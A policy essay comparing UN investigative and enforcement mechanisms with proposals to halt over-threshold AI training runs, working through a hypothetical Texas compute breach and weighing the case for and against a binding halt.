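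The newest international initiative is much less developed. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). He has not proposed a threshold, a voting rule or a penalty, and he leaves office at the end of December. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports a more concrete idea from French President Emmanuel Macron, who wants access to markets to depend on companies accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. Eighteen heads of state and government have signed the call. A group of governments could impose this condition without American or Chinese consent, though like the EU they could only affect sales.

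National laws would have to carry out any of these agreements, because governments, not treaties, control companies. The most prominent American proposal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 30 November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for federal legislation. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law would allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its capabilities passed set thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up, but the article does not describe the block as automatic.

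The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The law itself would impose the pause, without requiring a finding from an expert panel.

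Both proposals face a domestic veto. Wiblin estimates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats from January. An AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is possible because several Republican senators want action. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard unless Congress weakens the rules. Trump agreed with Xi on guardrails, but he might still reject a law restricting American companies.

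### A training run over the limit

Suppose most states, including the United States and China, agree that nobody may use more than 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model without approval. They appoint a panel of experts to report suspected breaches. A company then starts a 120-day training run in Texas with 200,000 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The panel can estimate the number of chips from purchase records, satellite images and electricity use. It also needs to know what share of the chips' capacity the company is using, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A former employee tells the panel that the share is about 40 per cent. That would mean 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or roughly 5.5 × 10²⁶ by day 80, which is above the limit.

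The company denies this and refuses to show its records. If it used only 30 per cent of the chips' capacity, it would have performed about 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations by day 80 and would not cross the limit until day 97. The employee's account fits the other evidence, so the panel reports on day 80 that it has reasonable grounds to believe there has been a breach, though it has not proved one. The training run has 40 days left.

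#### The Security Council and an evidence mechanism

The Security Council could declare the run a threat to peace and order the United States to stop it. The American ambassador could veto the order, and if the data centre were in Guizhou, China could do the same. As with Myanmar, the Council might never vote because members expect a veto. Even without a veto, the Council could act too slowly, since it took 65 days to act on the Darfur report.

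States could instead ask the General Assembly to create a mechanism to collect evidence, like the one for Syria. It could record the former employee's testimony, obtain chip sales records from abroad and establish who approved the run. Its investigators would still need American permission to enter the data centre. The evidence might later help a regulator punish the company for lying, but the training would finish long before then. The company could also copy the finished model within hours, so a later judgment might not undo the harm.

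#### A court that can issue interim orders

If the agreement let states sue each other, another member could ask the International Court of Justice to suspend the training while it considered the case. The panel's evidence might be enough for this interim order, since the court does not require proof of a breach to grant one.

The United States and China would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction. Both rejected it under the Genocide Convention, and neither accepts the court's general compulsory jurisdiction. They would probably seek the same exemption from an AI agreement.

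The International Court of Justice can act faster than it did for The Gambia, which waited 73 days for an order. In March 1999 Germany asked the court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and the judges issued an order the next day. Arizona executed him anyway, and in 2001 the court ruled that the United States had broken its obligations. A state could likewise ignore an order to stop training an AI model and finish the model. Efforts to enforce the order would go back to the Security Council.

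#### A snapback rule

The agreement could copy the rule for Iran, so that the right to train large models would lapse automatically after a complaint unless the members voted to restore it. With Iran's 30-day waiting period, the halt would start on day 110 and prevent only the last ten days of training. A seven-day period would prevent more training but give the company less time to correct a mistake in the panel's report.

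Persuading the great powers to accept such a rule would be the hardest part. Russia and China agreed to snapback for Iran, which has no veto, and the restored sanctions did not target either of them. Under this rule, the United States would have to let China start a procedure that could stop an American company, and China would have to accept the same risk. Even if both signed, the accused government might say the complaint was invalid, as Russia and China did over Iran. It could also block the appointment of inspectors if that required a separate vote.

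#### A national regulator

An American regulator could act fastest if it had the legal power to halt training, but no federal law gives a regulator that power. With it, the regulator could demand the company's computing records on day 80, settle the dispute over the chips' use and order the run to stop that afternoon. A federal court could enforce the order. Even if Congress passed such a law, the company could ask a judge to suspend the order, and the president could appoint a regulator who was reluctant to use the power.

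The Chinese authorities could stop a company in Guizhou without a new law of this kind. They might refuse if they considered the model important to national security, or if they suspected the panel of serving American interests. They might also announce a halt and let the training continue at another site. Other governments would need inspections, or reliable monitoring of the chips, to know whether the training had stopped.

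European regulators could act in either case if the developer wanted to sell its model in the EU. The threat of losing EU customers might persuade the developer to stop, but it would matter less if the developer mainly wanted the model for its own research or its government wanted it for military use.

### How far the analogy holds

AI is in some ways a harder case than the atrocities UN commissions investigate. Sudan, Syria and Myanmar had to rely on permanent members to protect them, but the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, which can veto Council action themselves. A halt would also have to come quickly. Kushayb's conviction still mattered to victims in Darfur after twenty years, but an order to halt a model's training can't prevent it once the model is finished.

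Legislation has a similar timing problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) warns that AI could change from an amusing toy into an immensely powerful technology in the several years Congress can take to act. It is therefore risky to wait for a finding before creating the authority to respond to it.

An AI panel's finding may be harder to make than a UN commission's. A commission investigates past events, such as the burning of a village, while an AI panel may have to predict what a model will do once people use it or once it has more computing power. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. A limit on computing avoids much of this problem because experts can count operations, but it could stop a harmless model and miss a dangerous one that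 a company trained more efficiently.

Other differences make a halt easier. A company can stop a training run by turning off some machines, whereas stopping the killings in Darfur would have required a government to restrain its own forces and allied militias during a war. Frontier data centres are also hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity. Companies sometimes slow down by choice, too. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. This shows that such a delay is technically and commercially possible, but Anthropic chose the timing and can end the delay when it likes.

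States can also agree on the consequences before anyone knows whom they will affect. The United States tried this with nuclear weapons in 1946, when Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy and said that no veto should protect a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs while the new system was built. China could object for a similar reason to an AI agreement that froze an American lead.

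Rival states have nevertheless accepted binding limits before because they feared each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. No court or Council vote forced them to. Each complied because it wanted the other's missiles gone and could check that they were. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew. Mutual interest can therefore keep states in compliance for decades without an enforcement body, but the agreement may not survive once one side believes the other is cheating.

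Some evidence suggests that the US and China share an interest in AI safety. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But three days before they met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent still described an American technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments seem worried enough to talk, but neither has offered to let the other inspect its data centres.

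### The case against a binding halt

Amodei supports a slower pace but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He has an interest in this conclusion because his company would lose revenue in a long pause, but the argument about rivals does not depend on his motives. If American companies obeyed a halt while Chinese companies secretly continued, or the reverse, the halt could make the world more dangerous. This is a strong objection to a halt that the parties cannot verify, but it is weaker if both sides are inspected.

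A halt could also weaken defences. Amodei says AI systems can be the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A hospital under attack from criminals using an existing model would gain nothing from a delay in training a better defensive one. This is a reason to let companies keep using and repairing current models during a halt, but a weaker reason to continue a training run whose developers cannot say whether they will be able to control the result.

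Mistakes would also cause large losses. In the Texas example, if chip time costs two dollars an hour, leaving 200,000 chips idle for thirty days would waste about $290 million. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. Patients waiting for a drug that the model might have helped discover could lose more. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a low standard for imposing such losses, especially if a rival government supplied some of the evidence.

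Anyone who can trigger a halt might abuse that power. Saudi Arabia and its allies lobbied to close the Yemen inquiry, and governments would have at least as much reason to lobby over a finding that could cripple a rival country's leading company. A panel of independent experts would help, as would a rule letting the company answer the evidence before a judge.

Supporters of stronger limits have the opposite worry. Westover and Sheffield fear that if regulators approve models one by one, companies will continue dangerous work with official approval. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will back the law Amodei describes. He says the only federal bill it has supported would have done none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have let the government block a dangerous model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

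Many of the objections to a halt have less force if it is short. Judges already accept weaker evidence for arrest warrants and interim orders because they can reverse those decisions later. A regulator could stop a training run for thirty days on reasonable grounds, inspect the records, and need stronger evidence to extend the halt. In the Texas case, that would be enough time to count the operations, but it might not be enough to find out whether the model was dangerous. If nobody knew by the thirtieth day, the law would need a rule on whether training could resume.
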